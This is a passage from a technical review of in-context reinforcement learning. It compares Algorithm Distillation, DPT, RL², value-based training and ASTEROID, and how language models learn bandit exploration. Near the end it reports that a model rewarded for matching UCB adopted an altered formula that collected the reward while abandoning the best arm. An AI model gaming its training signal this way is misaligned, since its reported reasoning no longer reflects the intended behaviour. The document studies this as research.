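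An ideal DPT network would also learn the odd-arm prior, because it samples from a posterior whose prior is the training distribution. Two papers on related networks support this. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) attributes the advantage of a transformer trained on optimal actions partly to prior knowledge from its training data. *Pretraining Decision Transformers with Reward Prediction for In-Context Multi-task Structured Bandit Learning* (2024) contrasts LinUCB, which estimates rewards from the test task alone, with a transformer that "has a strong prior based on the training data".

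Lee and colleagues found DPT robust to new levels of reward noise and to a switch from continuous rewards to rewards of 0 or 1. But in their bandits, every arm was equally likely to be the best in both training and testing, so a prior about particular arms could not mislead the network. In the reversed bandit, the mismatch factor in DPT's regret bound would be 0.95/0.05 = 19.

AD's robustness may therefore have come from UCB rather than imitation. This is an inference from how the methods work, since neither paper trained DPT on the odd-even bandit.

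### How much a wrong prior should cost

The factor of 19 is an upper limit on how much average regret can grow, so the actual increase may be smaller. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) proves for a special case that, with a poor prior, the worst-case regret of Thompson sampling grows as $\sqrt{T/p}$, where $p$ is the prior probability of the true reward model. Lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies $\sqrt{T/p}$ by about three.

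Another bound, from *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021), limits the reward lost to a wrong prior to

$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B$$

Here $H$ is the number of pulls, $B$ is the largest possible gap between the arms' average rewards, and $\mathrm{TV}$ measures the difference between the two priors on a scale from 0 to 1. For the odd-even reversal, with $H = 100$, $B = 1$ and $\mathrm{TV} = 0.9$, the bound is 18,000. An agent can lose at most 100 in 100 pulls, so this bound gives no information.

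With Sinii and colleagues' success rates and rewards of 0 or 1, an ideal agent would usually notice that a bandit is reversed within about ten pulls, leaving some 90 to exploit the reversal. An untried odd arm fails 25 per cent of the time in an ordinary bandit and 75 per cent of the time in a reversed one, so each failure on a new odd arm triples the odds that the bandit is reversed. Those odds start at 1 to 19. After three failures in a row they are 27 to 19, and the even arms already look better. A success divides the odds by three, but in a reversed bandit failures on new odd arms are three times as common as successes.

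If Laskin and colleagues' bandit had similar rewards, a correctly learned prior should have hurt RL²'s performance only slightly. RL²'s failure suggests that it had not become Bayes-optimal and had learned a cruder rule, perhaps to ignore the even arms.

That mistake would barely reduce reward in training. With ten arms and the same success rates, the best odd arm succeeds 92 per cent of the time on average in ordinary bandits and 42 per cent of the time in reversed ones. A network that always found the best odd arm but never tried an even one would lose 0.5 per pull in one training bandit out of 20, or 0.025 per pull overall, which is less than 3 per cent of the available reward. In the test, it would earn 0.44 per pull, less than the 0.5 from pulling arms at random.

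DPT's loss would penalize the same neglect more heavily. If a DPT network gave the best even arm a probability of 0.01 in reversed bandits, even when the record made the answer obvious, its loss on those predictions would be 4.6. This would add 0.23 to the average loss over all bandits, a tenth of the loss from guessing at random among ten arms. DPT might therefore handle the reversal in practice, even though its ideal policy starts from the same prior as RL²'s. If so, the reason would be partly the way imitation scores errors.

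The source of the training data could also matter. UCB tries every arm in every bandit, so AD's training data included many pulls of even arms, which were the better ones in one bandit out of 20. RL² generates its own data, so once it had mostly stopped trying even arms, it would have had few chances to learn when they were worth trying. The original comparison cannot separate this effect from the effect of the training target.

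### A neutral teacher is not enough

Sinii and colleagues showed that imitating a teacher that has no prior does not guarantee robustness. In a version of Dark Room where each action was a sequence of three moves, they trained ordinary AD on histories from Q-learning, which had to discover what each action did in every task. When they reordered the actions after training, AD's success rate fell. Each action had always had the same effect in training, so the network could rely on that effect without inferring it from the history. Training on reordered actions did not solve the problem.

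Their modified AD avoids it by giving every action a new random code at each training step and at the start of a test, so the network cannot learn that a particular code means "left" or yields a high reward. The random codes also make it harder to learn a preference for odd arms during training, which complicates their repeat of the odd-even test. The network may have succeeded there as much because of its design as because of the algorithm it imitates.

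The second result concerns the loss. Normally, training rewards the modified network for making its output more similar to the code of the teacher's action than to the other codes. When Sinii and colleagues instead penalized the squared distance to the right code and always chose the action with the closest code, the network tried an average of 2.4 arms per bandit, down from 19.3. Its score fell from 0.98 to 0.63, on a scale where Thompson sampling scores 1. The teacher, which explored well, was the same in both cases.

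An experiment on the odd-even bandit could separate these explanations by changing AD's teacher. One AD network would learn from UCB, a second from a Thompson sampler whose prior includes the 95-to-5 split, and a third from the trained RL² network. If robustness comes from the teacher, the third network should fail on the reversed bandits as RL² did, while the first should still perform well. If the third did clearly better than RL², imitation itself would be adding robustness. A DPT network trained on the same bandits would help show whether the prior is the problem. If it performed well on the reversed bandits, the prior alone could not explain RL²'s failure. An RL² network trained with the arms renumbered at random in every bandit could not learn a preference for odd arms, so its score on the reversed bandits would show how well return training works without a misleading prior.

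## Separating the training target from the source of the data

AD and DPT learn by imitation from a fixed dataset, while RL² learns from the returns of its own histories. The methods differ in both training target and data source, so either could have caused RL²'s failure on the reversed bandit. Researchers have since trained networks with the other two combinations, which are imitation on the network's own histories and learning from returns in a fixed dataset.

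| Training target | Histories from a fixed dataset | Histories from the learner itself |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent's action | AD, DPT | ASTEROID |
| Return | Q-learning on AD's data | RL² |

In *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) kept AD's network and data but trained the network to maximize return. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) introduced ASTEROID, which keeps DPT's target, the action of an expert that knows the hidden facts, but has the network produce its own histories.

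### Learning values from stored histories

Tarasov and colleagues' networks use the same transformer as AD. Instead of action probabilities, they output a value for each action, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow it. Suppose the dataset records action $a_t$ and reward $r_t$ after context $h_t$. The simplest version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_\theta(h_t, a_t) - r_t - \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(h_{t+1}, a')\right)^2\right]$$

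Here $Q_\theta$ is the network's value estimate, $\bar\theta$ marks a slowly changing copy of it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The loss moves the value of the recorded action towards its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. After training, the network takes the action with the highest value. Its input includes the record of the task so far, so the values change as it gathers experience.

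A network trained this way can outperform every agent in its data by combining parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one recorded episode runs from the start to a junction and turns left into a dead end. Another begins elsewhere, reaches the same junction and turns right to the goal. An imitator would turn left at the junction half the time. Training with the value loss gives a high value to the right turn, and then to the steps from the start to the junction, even though no recorded agent went from the start to the goal.

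The maximum in the loss favours overestimated values, and stored data can't correct the estimate for an action that no recorded agent tried in a given situation. Tarasov and colleagues compared three versions of the loss. DQN uses it unchanged. CQL adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions in general and raises those of recorded actions. IQL judges the next situation only by actions in the data, with more weight on the better ones.

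Only DQN has a training target based purely on return. CQL is partly trained to imitate, because its penalty equals AD's loss, apart from a constant, when its values are converted to probabilities with a softmax. Tarasov and colleagues describe CQL as lying between DQN and AD, and they added the same penalty to IQL in three of their four main grid tasks.

### Gains over Algorithm Distillation

The study covers more than 150 datasets. Most come from four simulated locomotion tasks and from two sizes each of Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door, where the source algorithm was ordinary Q-learning. In these two grid environments, Tarasov and colleagues varied the number of training goals and recorded either one or five histories per goal. They also trained on either the whole of each history or only its early, middle or late third. The score is the network's return over 100 episodes divided by an expert's,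 so an agent that matched the expert from the first episode would score 1.

On goals absent from training, the average score across the grid datasets was 28.8 per cent higher than AD's with CQL, 23.7 per cent higher with IQL and 16.6 per cent higher with DQN. The size of the gain depended on the quality of the data:

| Part of each history | AD | DQN | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
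| Middle third | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Late third | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Whole history | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

In the early third, the learner seldom reaches the goal, so AD has little competent behaviour to copy, while a value loss can pick out the few moves that led to reward. In the late third, the learner goes almost straight to the goal, which gives AD good actions to copy but DQN few examples of what happens after a bad one.

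In the locomotion tasks, training only to maximize return did worse than imitation. TD3, a counterpart of DQN for continuous actions, scored 0.54 on whole histories, while AD scored 0.81. Adding a penalty for departing from the recorded actions raised TD3's score to 0.99.

These comparisons are not entirely fair to AD. The return-trained networks also received the step number and a marker for the end of an episode, which AD did not. AD did have an advantage in tuning, however, since its grid had 54 settings, against 9 for CQL and 18 for IQL. In the smaller Dark Key-to-Door, with one history per goal, Tarasov and colleagues also trained the value networks without the extra inputs. The averages below come from the scores they list for individual datasets.

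| Part of each history | AD | DQN, same inputs as AD | DQN, extra inputs | CQL, same inputs as AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Middle third | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Late third | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

This comparison is the closest in the study to changing only the target. With the same inputs, switching the target from imitation to return tripled the score on early data, made almost no difference on middle data and cut it by more than half on late data. CQL, which combines the two targets, beat AD on all three types of data.

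### Few goals, shuffled histories and mixed rules

AD depended more than CQL on having several histories of the same task. In the larger Dark Key-to-Door, with 500 training goals, AD's score fell from 0.78 with five histories per goal to 0.35 with one, while CQL's fell only from 0.89 to 0.83.

AD performed best with very little data. In the 9 × 9 Dark Room with 20 training goals and one history for each, AD scored 0.32, CQL 0.23, IQL 0.20 and DQN 0.08. With 40 goals, AD still led CQL by 0.43 to 0.36. Tarasov and colleagues suspected that their networks were too large for so few examples, but smaller networks did not fix the value methods' poor results. They suggest that accurate values are harder to learn than actions when data is this scarce. In a version of the room with camera images, AD also led CQL with 20 goals, but only by 0.32 to 0.31, and CQL led with 40 and 70.

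Shuffling the episodes removes the gradual improvement that AD is meant to learn, so it should hurt AD more than training with a value loss, which needs only an action, its reward and what came next. In the two larger grids, the return-trained networks outperformed AD on shuffled data on average, although CQL did worse than AD on one dataset. Sorting the shuffled episodes from low to high return restored some order, and CQL still outperformed AD in both grids. However, DQN and IQL unexpectedly did worse on sorted data than on shuffled data in Dark Room, and Tarasov and colleagues have no explanation for this.

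In XLand-MiniGrid, a large family of grid tasks with varying rules and goals, training to maximise return roughly doubled the score, from 0.22 for AD to between 0.40 and 0.46 for DQN, CQL and IQL. The training set was 1 per cent of the original and consisted of the first third of each history, the kind of data on which AD does worst. Episodes in that set had an average return of 0.48. In the last test episode, IQL's return was 0.45 and AD's was 0.21, so IQL roughly matched the agents in its data.

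To test altered dynamics, Tarasov and colleagues built two versions of the 19 × 19 Dark Room in which the same action could have different effects, such as moving the agent in the opposite direction. Each training history came from a single version. In the test, each half of the room followed a different version's rules.

| Test room | AD | DQN | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
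| Two sets of rules | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The return-trained networks kept about half of their score and AD kept about a third, but none of them performed well. No method averaged more than 0.08 for goals in one half of the mixed room.

### How far ahead the return reaches

The return in these experiments covers a much shorter period than it does in RL². Tarasov and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the grids and settled on 0.7 or 0.8. The shortest episodes last 20 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.7, a reward 20 steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value. Training therefore gave almost no credit for gathering information that would increase reward in a later episode. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Duan and colleagues used for RL², the same reward would keep 82 per cent of its value.

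A short horizon is enough in Dark Room because the agent loses no reward by searching. Every untried square might be the goal, so stepping onto one has a positive immediate expected reward, and an agent trained to maximize reward over only the next few steps will still search. Norman and Clune's tasks require an agent to give up reward in one episode to do better in the next, which such an agent would not do. These networks learned from reward, but their exploration across episodes is mostly a by-product, like that of the greedy bandit network trained with a discount of zero. The lower left corner of the table therefore differs from RL² in its horizon as well as its data.

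### A second test of the return target

*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) combines a value loss with imitation in a DPT-style network. The network learns values much as IQL does, then learns to predict the recorded actions, with more weight on those with higher than usual estimated value. It also receives a compressed description of the task from a separate model that predicts rewards and next states.

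Removing each component in turn shows the effect of the value loss with and without the compressed description. The table gives average returns in three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, running at a required speed and walking in a required direction.

| Version | Reach | Running speed | Walking direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component (DPT) | 737 | −78 | 591 |
| Value loss only | 792 | −56 | 694 |
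| Task description only | 752 | −64 | 784 |
| Both | 807 | −35 | 813 |

The value loss helped in all six comparisons. But on walking direction, the better task description helped more than the value loss did, so a network's inputs can matter as much as its training target.

In a test of stitching, Liu and colleagues trained only on suboptimal episodes and tested on the same tasks. The full method beat the best return in its data, while DPT and the version without a value loss never did. An imitator can still outperform a demonstrator whose mistakes are random, as Zisman and colleagues' network had done, because it can average those mistakes out. A value loss can also correct mistakes that the recorded agents made consistently, provided the data contains better behavior.

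### Putting the network's own histories in the context

Imitation from a fixed dataset can produce directed exploration. *Behavioral Exploration* (Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine, 2025) trains a network to predict expert actions from a history of observations and a number describing how much new ground the expert's next moves would cover. Setting that number high at deployment makes the network choose expert-like behaviour that it has not yet tried. The dataset still determines which histories the network has learned to respond to.

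This seriously restricts DPT in large tasks. Random behaviour produces plenty of informative records in a small grid, but a four-legged robot that moves its joints at random is unlikely to get far. Its records therefore contain hardly any evidence about where a distant goal might be, and the network gets few examples of what an expert would do after a failed search.

ASTEROID replaces the random records with the network's own. For tasks that last several episodes, training goes as follows:

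1. The network learns from an expert's episodes with an empty context.
2. It plays $k$ episodes in each of many training tasks, starting with $k = 1$. These episodes become contexts.
3. The expert, which knows the hidden facts, plays one episode of each task. Its actions become the targets for that task's context.
4. The network trains on all the examples collected so far. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat with $k$ increased by one.

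When a prize is behind one of three doors, the network from step 1 picks a door at random in every episode. In the first round, some of its contexts show door 1 empty, and the expert's targets for these are split evenly between doors 2 and 3. The retrained network therefore tries a different door after one failure. In the second round, some of its contexts show two different doors empty, and the target for these is always the remaining door. Each round teaches the network to handle records slightly longer than those it could already produce sensibly.

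The network acts without access to the hidden facts, so its histories are compliant, and the expert's targets have the same probabilities as the actions posterior sampling would choose.

Because the expert plays a whole episode in step 3, ASTEROID's network learns to keep to one guess about the goal until the episode ends. Its input also includes the earlier steps of the current episode, which in training are the expert's, as in the version of DPT that Lee and colleagues analysed mathematically. DAgger, a standard imitation method, also uses the learner's own histories, but it asks the expert for the right action at each step the learner takes. If the goal may be to the left or the right, the expert's answers at every step point left in half the tasks and right in the other half. A network trained this way learns to choose a direction anew at each step, so it wanders back and forth.

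In tasks that last only one episode, such as finding an object on a table by touch, the network acts for part of the episode, and the expert then takes over from the state the network has reached. In the robot tasks, the expert took over 20 to 50 per cent of the way through the episode in the first round and 40 to 90 per cent of the way through in the third.

### How imitation errors compound

Poddar and colleagues use an upper bound to argue that training on a network's own histories prevents errors from building up. They treat each episode as a single choice, in which the agent guesses the hidden facts and acts on that guess until the episode ends. Let $\varepsilon$ be the network's error per episode, roughly the probability that its guess differs from the one posterior sampling would have produced. An episode's return lies between 0 and 1, and a wrong guess affects only the episode in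 which it occurs.

An offline imitator has error $\varepsilon$ on the histories in its dataset. At deployment it faces its own histories, which may already have departed from the familiar kind. Each earlier episode could have caused the departure with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so by episode $k$ the probability that it has happened is at most $(k-1)\varepsilon$. Adding the new error gives at most $k\varepsilon$ for that episode, and over $K$ episodes

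$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\varepsilon = \frac{K(K+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

The offline bound on lost return grows with $\varepsilon K^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error and $K$ is the number of episodes. When training covers the network's own histories, the quadratic term disappears and the total loss is at most $\varepsilon K$. With an error of 0.01 and 40 episodes, the loss is at most 8.2 episodes' worth of return under the offline bound and at most 0.4 when training covers the network's own histories.

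In the doors example, suppose a network occasionally reopens a door it has already found empty. A posterior sampler never does this, so if one produced the training data, no context in that data contains the same failure twice. The network has no examples of how to act after a repeated failure and may keep opening the empty door. ASTEROID would add the record of these failures to the next round of training, with an expert's action as the target. The mistake still wastes one episode, but the network learns how to act after it.

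Both results are worst-case bounds. An offline network that responds sensibly to unfamiliar records will also have an error that grows in proportion to $K$, and DPT's regret on familiar bandits stayed close to that of Thompson sampling for 500 rounds. The offline bound assumes that a posterior sampler produced the stored contexts, which is a more favourable condition than random behaviour. For ASTEROID, $\varepsilon$ is instead an average over the histories of successive versions of the network, and the guarantee holds for at least one of those versions, provided that training keeps the average low. Since $\varepsilon$ could be larger on such shifting data, the formulas alone do not determine which method loses less. The experiments compare returns and do not measure how this error grows with the number of episodes.

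### Mazes, walking robots and blind grasping

Poddar and colleagues compared ASTEROID with ten other methods across 11 environments, including grid worlds, mazes, household object search and robot manipulation. ASTEROID earned roughly twice the return of the alternatives for the same amount of exploration at test time. On the manipulation tasks, it needed up to about 100 times fewer training interactions than reinforcement learning.

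The contrast was largest for a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that had to find a hidden goal over several episodes. RL² and DPT both had success rates near zero, while ASTEROID usually found the goal and then returned to it. DPT had learned from random behaviour, and RL² had to learn to walk, search and remember from a reward given only at the goal.

RL²'s failure there is evidence that training was hard. On a 5 × 5 Dark Room, the return-trained methods learned search strategies competitive with ASTEROID's. But when a task requires a long sequence of skilled movements before any reward, a network that still acts at random gets almost no reward to learn from, whereas an expert's actions provide a target at every step.

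The expert also solves part of the problem that return training would otherwise have to solve. In the grids and navigation tasks, it was a route planner that took almost no compute to run. In the manipulation tasks, it was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, which the comparison of training interactions leaves out. In one of these tasks, the robot had to find a peg using a camera on its wrist and insert the peg into a hole. An expert that knew the positions of the peg and hole succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time after about eight hours of training, while reinforcement learning from the camera images took about four days to reach 10 per cent. ASTEROID gains much of its efficiency by dividing the problem, so that one system learns to handle the peg and another learns to find it.

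In one version of the key-and-door task, the agent received a reward of 1 at every step after picking up the key and another 1 for reaching the door, which ended the episode. Poddar and colleagues say this reward trapped the return-trained methods in a poor strategy. Under these rules, however, an agent with the key would collect more reward by staying away from the door until the last moment. An imitator goes to the door because the expert does. A low score for return training may therefore partly reflect a reward that did not match the intended task.

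Poddar and colleagues also compared ASTEROID with Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, on the peg task. Claude almost never succeeded when it chose the robot's movements directly, so they had it write short control programs after looking at the camera images. With only the wrist camera, Claude then succeeded about 50 per cent of the time and ASTEROID about 78 per cent. When nothing was hidden, Claude succeeded about 65 per cent of the time and the expert about 90 per cent. Poddar and colleagues conclude that such models still lack the ability to explore through context. But the gap was 25 points with full information and 28 points without it, so most of it could come from handling the peg rather than searching for it.

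A real robot arm then had to pick up a cube with its cameras off and no touch sensors. It could detect a miss only by its gripper closing completely. After a failed attempt, a network trained to imitate the expert got into unfamiliar positions, while ASTEROID's network kept trying new places. ASTEROID's success rate was 40 per cent higher, but each method had only ten trials, and the cube was always within an area of 10 by 2 centimetres.

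ASTEROID's most basic limitation comes from its training target, which lets it learn to search only by doing things that the expert does in some task. Like DPT, it would therefore never learn to read the sign that names the right door, even though it uses the network's own histories. The method also needs an expert with access to the hidden facts in training, although a small amount of random noise in the expert's actions did not reduce performance on a grasping task.

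### Which factor matters for robustness

Neither study repeated the reversed bandit, but the results from fixed datasets suggest that a return target alone does not make a network fragile. When Tarasov and colleagues moved from training goals to new ones, AD's average score on whole histories fell from 0.62 to 0.50, DQN's fell from 0.74 to 0.57, and the scores of CQL and IQL both fell from 0.78 to 0.63. All four kept about four-fifths of their score, so the return target improved performance on both sets of goals but did not help it carry over to new ones.

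Liu and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. They trained on low running speeds and tested on higher ones. Their method's return was 48 points lower on the higher speeds than on familiar ones, and AD's was 45 points lower, though their method still had the higher return. They credit its performance on the new speeds to the compressed task description, but they did not test it on those speeds without the value loss.

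These shifts were milder than the bandit's reversal. The reversal contradicted the network's training, in which odd arms were usually better, while the new goals in the grid were only unfamiliar. A more direct test would train DQN on UCB's histories from the odd-even bandit, which include many pulls of the even arms. If DQN still did not choose those arms after the reversal, a return target could cause the failure even when the data is balanced. If it did choose them, the more likely cause would be that RL² generates its own training data.

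The evidence about self-generated histories shows that ASTEROID copes better with the consequences of its own choices, not that it copes better with new kinds of task. In a navigation task, its training goals lay on a semicircle at a distance of 0.7 from the start. It achieved 99 per cent of the best possible return at that distance, 98 per cent at 0.75 and 41 per cent at 1.0. Poddar and colleagues do not report the same test for DPT or RL², so the result does not show whether the source of the histories made the decline smaller or larger.

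ASTEROID's lead over DPT does not isolate the effect of the histories' source either, because the methods also differ in other ways. ASTEROID lengthens its contexts gradually and takes its targets from complete expert episodes, whereas DPT's targets are the expert's actions in randomly chosen situations. The complete episodes clearly matter, because DAgger used the learner's own histories and still did worse than plain imitation of the expert. Testing ASTEROID with random contexts and everything else unchanged would separate these effects.

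The two-by-two table also leaves out what the teacher knows. DPT and ASTEROID learn from an expert with access to the hidden facts, while AD, RL² and the Q-learning networks do not. Poddar and colleagues partly controlled for this by including methods that combine reinforcement learning with the same kind of expert help. Those methods still needed far more interactions on the manipulation tasks, so the expert's knowledge cannot fully explain ASTEROID's efficiency.

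## Language models trained to explore by imitation and by reward

Most of the networks compared so far began training with random weights, but a language model has already been trained to predict human-written text, including text about bandits and how to play them. Researchers have used both imitation and reward to train such models to explore, mostly on bandits described in words. The model reads a record of its earlier pulls and rewards, writes some reasoning and names the next arm.

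### Exploration before training on bandits

Without such training, small language models tend to stop exploring too early. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on bandits with ten arms and 50 pulls. With written reasoning, the model with 2 billion parameters tried 40 per cent of the arms on average, and the models with 9 and 27 billion tried 65 per cent. After about ten pulls they hardly tried anything new and mostly kept to the best arm they had found. Without written reasoning, all three tried only a quarter of the arms.

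When Schmied and colleagues told the largest model to calculate UCB's scores before choosing an arm, it identified the right arm 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it pulled that arm only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pulled the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried. When a fixed rule made it try every arm once at the start, its regret was close to UCB's.

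The smallest model had a different fault. It repeated whichever arm appeared most often in its record, even when that arm gave low rewards. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this comes from pretraining, where copying a frequent pattern is often a good prediction. The effect resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a network's own pulls count as evidence that an arm is good.

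Later tests found that models commit early to one option in other settings. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two peers should do a task over 50 rounds. They usually settled on one peer within a few rounds and kept choosing it, and in many runs it was the worse one. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters explored too little, while Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion performed about equally well.

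One remedy is to train the model to imitate an algorithm that explores well. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's next pull, applying AD's training target to a language model. They scored each agent by how often it earned significantly more reward than the other agents. Flash's score rose from 27.7 to 65.6 per cent with this training. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached at most 60.0 per cent without it, and UCB scored 90.6 per cent. On hard bandits with 20 arms, a version of Flash trained only on easy five-armed bandits scored 48.4 per cent, compared with 34.0 per cent for Flash without the training.

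### Four training signals

*When Greedy Wins* compared training by imitation with training on several kinds of reward, using Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the main setting, each bandit has five arms whose average rewards come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Individual rewards vary around each arm's average, also with a standard deviation of 1. The model receives the number of times it has pulled each arm and the average reward it has received from that arm.

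The imitation data consists of 32,768 situations from UCB's runs. Each is paired with a worked answer containing the calculation of UCB's score for every arm, a comparison of the scores, and the choice of the arm with the highest score. Training increases the probability of the whole answer, so the language model learns from the arithmetic as well as the choice.

In the other three methods, the model writes its own reasoning and plays the bandits itself, and PPO adjusts its weights towards higher reward. The simplest of these methods uses the bandit's reward, which is noisy because a good arm can give a low reward on any one pull.

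A second version removes that noise by scoring the chosen arm's true average on a scale from the worst arm to the best:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{\mu(a_t) - \mu_{\min}}{\mu^* - \mu_{\min}}$$

If the averages are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8, the three arms score 1, 0.6 and 0 on every pull. The model never sees the true averages, which affect only the training signal. According to the paper, this regret-shaped reward should leave the optimal policy unchanged. That holds within a single bandit, but dividing by the range also gives more weight to bandits whose arms have similar averages.

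The last reward is 1 when the model picks the arm that UCB would pick from the same record, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on the outcome of the pull. Later pulls don't count either, because the discount factor between pulls is zero. Although this is reinforcement learning, the exploration it produces is imitated. Like ASTEROID, the method trains the learner on its own histories, with another agent's choices as the target.

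Each training run covered 50 pulls per bandit. The tests lasted 300 pulls, so they also measured how well each strategy performed at six times the training length.

### Average reward and abandonment of the best arm

Average reward can hide a risky strategy, so *When Greedy Wins* also reports the suffix failure rate, a measure from earlier work by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. A run counts as a failure at pull 150 if the agent never picks the best arm from then until pull 300. The table gives the average reward per pull over 300 pulls and the share of 64 test runs that failed by this measure. The test bandits are of the same kind as those used in training.

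| Agent | Reward, 7B | Abandoned, 7B | Reward, 3B | Abandoned, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.79 | 0% | 0.43 | 12.5% |
| Imitation of worked calculations | 1.05 | 6.2% | 1.04 | 9.4% |
| Bandit reward | 1.01 | 4.7% | 0.69 | 7.8% |
| Regret-shaped reward | 1.01 | 6.2% | 0.75 | 1.6% |
| Reward for matching UCB | 1.05 | 9.4% | 0.95 | 17.2% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 4.7% | – | – |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 0% | – | – |
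| Greedy player | 1.01 | 25.0% | – | – |

All four methods brought the 7B model close to the standard algorithms. Over many such bandits, the best of the five arms averages about 1.16, so the model had little reward left to gain. The 3B model learned well only from UCB. When it was trained on the bandit's own reward, its reward stayed far below the greedy player's.

The greedy player's results show why the second measure is useful. It earned the same average as the 7B agent trained on bandit reward, but it abandoned the best arm in 16 of 64 runs, while the trained agent did so in three. That difference would matter in an application that plays a single important bandit, though it might not in one that plays thousands.

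Even a poor player can have a low abandonment rate. One that picks arms at random will almost never go 150 pulls without trying the best one. The untrained 7B model scored zero for a similar reason, since it took the arm with the best average on only 65 per cent of its pulls. The measure is informative when average reward is already high, and *DORA Explorer* (2026) still uses it this way, alongside regret, for language-model agents on bandits.

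The differences in the table are also small, since each run accounts for 1.6 percentage points. The 7B agent rewarded for matching UCB abandoned the best arm in six runs, while UCB did so in three, a difference that could easily be chance. The 3B results make the difference more believable, because the 3B agent abandoned the best arm in 11 runs. But the untrained 3B model had already done so in eight.

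Before training, the 7B model's share of pulls on the best arm varied around a middle value from run to run. After training, the share was either very high or very low in most runs, as it is for a greedy player. The 7B agent rewarded for matching UCB chose the best arm on 85.7 per cent of pulls overall, more than any other agent, but it also had the highest abandonment rate of the four trained 7B agents.

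### Why students of UCB became greedier than UCB

UCB rarely explores in the situations used to train models to imitate it. Over 50 pulls, 83.3 per cent of its choices are greedy, compared with 90 per cent for the greedy player, whose first try of each of the five arms doesn't count as greedy. UCB therefore makes only about three exploratory pulls beyond its first try of each arm. An agent that tried every arm once and was greedy afterwards would agree with UCB on roughly 93 per cent of the pulls in UCB's own records, and would collect nearly all of the reward for matching UCB's choices.

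The teacher was greedy to begin with. *When Greedy Wins* used this score for an arm pulled $n$ times by round $t$:

$$\text{average} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}}$$

For the same value under the root, this margin is about a third as wide as in Slivkins's version.

The 7B agent rewarded for matching UCB went further and replaced the formula. In 98 per cent of its written reasoning it used

$$\text{average} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log (n+1)}{n}}$$

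where $C$ is a constant. In UCB, the margin of a neglected arm keeps growing because $t$ grows with every pull, whichever arm the player chooses. In the altered formula, the margin depends only on pulls of that arm, so it stays the same for as long as the agent ignores the arm.

Suppose the best arm happens to pay −0.2 on its first pull, while another arm has settled at an average of 0.8. With a constant of 0.5, UCB tries the best arm again after about 125 pulls. With the same constant, the altered formula gives that arm a score of 0.22 at both pull 125 and pull 10,000, so the agent never tries it again.

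The right formula appeared early in training, according to the paper, but the model often got the square roots and logarithms wrong. Since the reward depended only on the final choice, a correct formula with bad arithmetic got no more reward than a bad formula. Training then favoured rules that tolerate errors. The final agent still made arithmetic mistakes. In one printed example, it left out the square root and gave an arm pulled twice a margin of 0.549 instead of 0.741, though it still chose the right arm. When it departed from its formula, it chose the greedy arm more than 86 per cent of the time. On bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, training led to a different formula, $C/\sqrt{n}$, whose margin doesn't grow with time either.

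This greediness came from imperfect copying of a teacher that is greedy most of the time, not from pursuing the bandit's payoffs, which had no effect on the matching reward. The agent that imitated worked calculations was given the right formula in every example and was hardly greedier than UCB, taking the greedy arm 95.5 per cent of the time over 300 pulls, compared with UCB's 95.4. But its calculation errors jumped at pull 51, the first beyond the length of its training runs.

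### Which agents transferred to other bandits

In *When Greedy Wins*, the agent rewarded for matching UCB transferred reliably between bandits with normally distributed rewards and bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. The agents trained on bandit reward or regret-shaped reward varied more in their worst cases across this change. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning transfers to new kinds of bandit more reliably than imitation does.

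The imitator matched UCB's choices on every kind of bandit tested after training on normally distributed rewards, but after training on rewards of 0 or 1, it failed on all the bandits with normally distributed rewards.

The failure came from arithmetic. Rewards of 0 and 1 never produce a negative average, so none of the worked examples contained a sum with a negative number. On bandits with negative rewards, the model often miscalculated the scores and then did not choose according to them. In one such test, it picked an arm that did not have the highest calculated score 78 per cent of the time. Lowering all the arms' averages by 1 raised that figure to 89 per cent, and raising them by 1 reduced it to 44 per cent. The paper attributes this to forgetting, since fine-tuning on a narrow set of calculations can damage more general skills.

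So the imitator's worst results provide little evidence about whether imitated exploration is fragile. The robust agent had the same teacher, but it learned from its own histories and wrote its own reasoning, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. UCB's formula works for any reward distribution, which probably helped both agents, as it seems to have helped AD on the reversed bandit.

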